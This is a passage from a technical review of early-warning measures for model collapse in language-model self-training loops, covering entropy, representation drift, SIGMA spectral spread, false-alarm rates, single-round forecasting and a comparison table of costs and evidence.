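Zhang also used the signal to control the loop, reducing the share of generated text as entropy fell. This prevented collapse in all five runs, but so did two controls that didn't use the signal. The average final perplexity was 11.9 with the entropy-driven schedule, 11.6 with a randomly shuffled version of it, and 10.9 with the share held at 27%, the average in the entropy-driven runs. Using less generated text was enough to prevent collapse, and timing the reduction by entropy had no measurable benefit. Zhang points out that the constant share was chosen with hindsight and expects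 the signal to help more when conditions change over time, which none of these experiments tested.

Zhang's other early signal is representation drift, which is how far the model's average internal activations on the fixed prompts move from one round to the next. Drift shrinks as the loop collapses, but it would also shrink in a healthy loop that is settling into a good stable state, so a developer can't distinguish the two from low drift alone. Zhang used drift only alongside entropy and didn't report how well it works by itself.

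### How widely the outputs spread

Another approach measures the variety of whole answers. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate, fixed model to turn each answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how much the answers vary along 384 perpendicular directions and adds up the logarithms of these amounts. If the variation in every direction halves, the total falls by 384 × ln(2), or about 266. Because of the logarithms, the total falls sharply when variation nearly vanishes in even a few directions, whereas an ordinary average would barely change.

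Gu and colleagues ran the small model OPT-125m for 50 rounds on technical text, using only generated data after the start. In a restarting loop, the measure ended at −151, equivalent to every direction losing about a third of its variation. In a continuing loop, it ended at −1,537, equivalent to every direction losing about 98%. They seem to have run each loop only once.

This signal was not especially quick to show that the two runs were separating. Their values were nearly the same for the first five rounds, reaching −139 with restarts and −127 without. They clearly separated only in round seven, at −145 and −277. The values for the loop without restarts were also erratic. They fell to −656 in round 11, climbed to −266 in round 16, which a developer might have mistaken for a recovery, and then dropped to −1,223 in round 20.

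It isn't clear that the measure gives earlier warning than simpler ones. Gu and colleagues report that in the continuing loop it fell before a few repeated phrases began to dominate the text. In the restarting loop, however, its correlation with the share of two-word sequences that were unique, which takes seconds to calculate, was 0.93. They deliberately left perplexity out of the comparison. A second, more cautious version of their measure ended the continuing loop at −2, so it detected almost none of the contraction.

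### Counting false alarms

A sensitive signal is useful only if it rarely appears in healthy runs. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* covers signals that appear when no transition is coming, and also describes systems that change suddenly without a signal. Masuda gives a simple example of the first problem, in which only the random noise increases. The variance then rises steadily and a common test gives a strong warning, although no transition is coming.

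Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, held every detector to the same false-alarm standard. A detector passed only if it raised an alarm in 3% to 7% of the quiet cases. Mullett tested six standard families of detectors, including variance and autocorrelation, on stock-market data around two crashes and on a simulated film recommender that learned from its own suggestions. None of them passed in either setting, and neither did Mullett's own detector.

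In the market data, the closest standard detector, based on autocorrelation, raised an alarm in 5 of 38 quiet periods (13%) and in only 1 of 16 periods around a crash (6%). In the recommender data, the closest detector raised false alarms in 1.4% of quiet cases and caught 11% of failures. Mullett's own detector never raised an alarm at its planned setting in any of about 40,000 cases. The market test is weak evidence because, with 38 quiet periods, exactly two false alarms would have met the rule. The recommender test, with 4,755 quiet cases, doesn't have this problem.

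Mullett did not run this test on language models. He read the average perplexities from Shumailov and colleagues' published curves and checked whether three indicators moved in the expected direction. All three did, and one of them measures the spread between replicas. Perplexity varied 13 to 15 times as much between five seeds after self-training began as before. Average perplexity jumped at the same time, so the spread gave no advance notice.

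Even a 5% false-alarm rate may be too high. If a detector has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in every round, a healthy ten-round loop has a 40% chance of triggering it at least once. False alarms can also outnumber real ones when divergence is rare. In Roe and colleagues' document setting, a trait grew in 12 of 270 runs. A detector that caught ten of those and raised a false alarm in 5% of the other runs would produce 23 alarms, 13 of them false. Showing that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 5% would take about 60 healthy loops without a single alarm.

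### Forecasting from separate single rounds

Zhang and colleagues, who studied the disappearing bags, make a forecast without waiting for a trend. They train many models for one round each, from different starting mixtures, and measure what each mixture turns into. They then link these single-round results in sequence to calculate the probability that, after six rounds, the typical examples of a rare group will have lost more than half their original share.

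The forecasts were fixed before the full loops were run to check them. For nine of ten kinds of model trained on simple two-dimensional data, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, the error was 16.4 points because the model's response to its training data changed over the rounds. A separate stability check over several rounds detected this change.

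To test whether self-training magnifies differences in a trait, a developer could prepare training sets with trait scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, run one round from each, and plot the new score against the old one. This looks feasible, though nobody seems to have tried it with a language model. Where the curve's slope is greater than 1, the loop magnifies small differences in the score. If the slope is greater than 1 at a point where the new score equals the old one, that point is a tipping point. Each starting score would need several runs to average out the noise. The method suits restarting loops best, because in a continuing loop two models with the same score can have different weights and respond differently to the same text.

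### Comparing the measures

The table first lists the measures that compare runs, ordered by likely usefulness, and then those that track a single run. The costs are for a ten-round loop.

| Measure | What it detects | Extra cost | Evidence in language-model loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output disagreement between twins | Two runs separating | One twin and one exact rerun | Tested within training runs, not from round to round |
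| Growth exponent from twins | Whether the loop magnifies the difference | Five pairs for three rounds, or 30 rounds | None from round to round |
| Recovery rate after a push | Weakening correction | About six rounds for three pushes | One run of a related test, with no early warning |
| Replica spread | How much chance affects the result | About 17 loops per recipe | Rose together with perplexity |
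| Entropy on fixed prompts | One run narrowing | One pass over the prompts per round | Usually early in five small runs, but late and false alarms in GPT-2 |
| Spectral measures such as SIGMA | One run's answers becoming alike | More than 384 answers per round | One run per setting, not compared with perplexity |

Output disagreement comes first because it can reveal a separation that doesn't show up in average scores. The developer has to compare it with the disagreement for an exact rerun and for a replica. If the rerun differs on 4% of answers, the replica on 60%, and the twins on 12%, 25% and 45% over three rounds, the twins' disagreement is approaching the replica's level.

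Whole answers may reach that ceiling within a few rounds. The KL divergence between the twins' predictions on fixed text needs no extra training and covers a wider range, so it is a better basis for a growth exponent. The exponent ranks second only because it takes several pairs of twins to make it trustworthy. Liu and colleagues' sensitivity score would need less compute, but nobody has tested it across rounds.

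For a single run, entropy is worth recording because it takes almost no compute, but a fixed threshold such as one half isn't reliable. It is more sensible to compare each run with earlier healthy runs of the same recipe at the same round. Entropy and spectral measures also need to be paired with a coherence check, because varied nonsense can look diverse. Two other checks take little compute and cover failures that both measures could miss. One counts a few rare features, such as question marks. The other looks for different prompts whose answers open with the same words, which points to a shared random seed.
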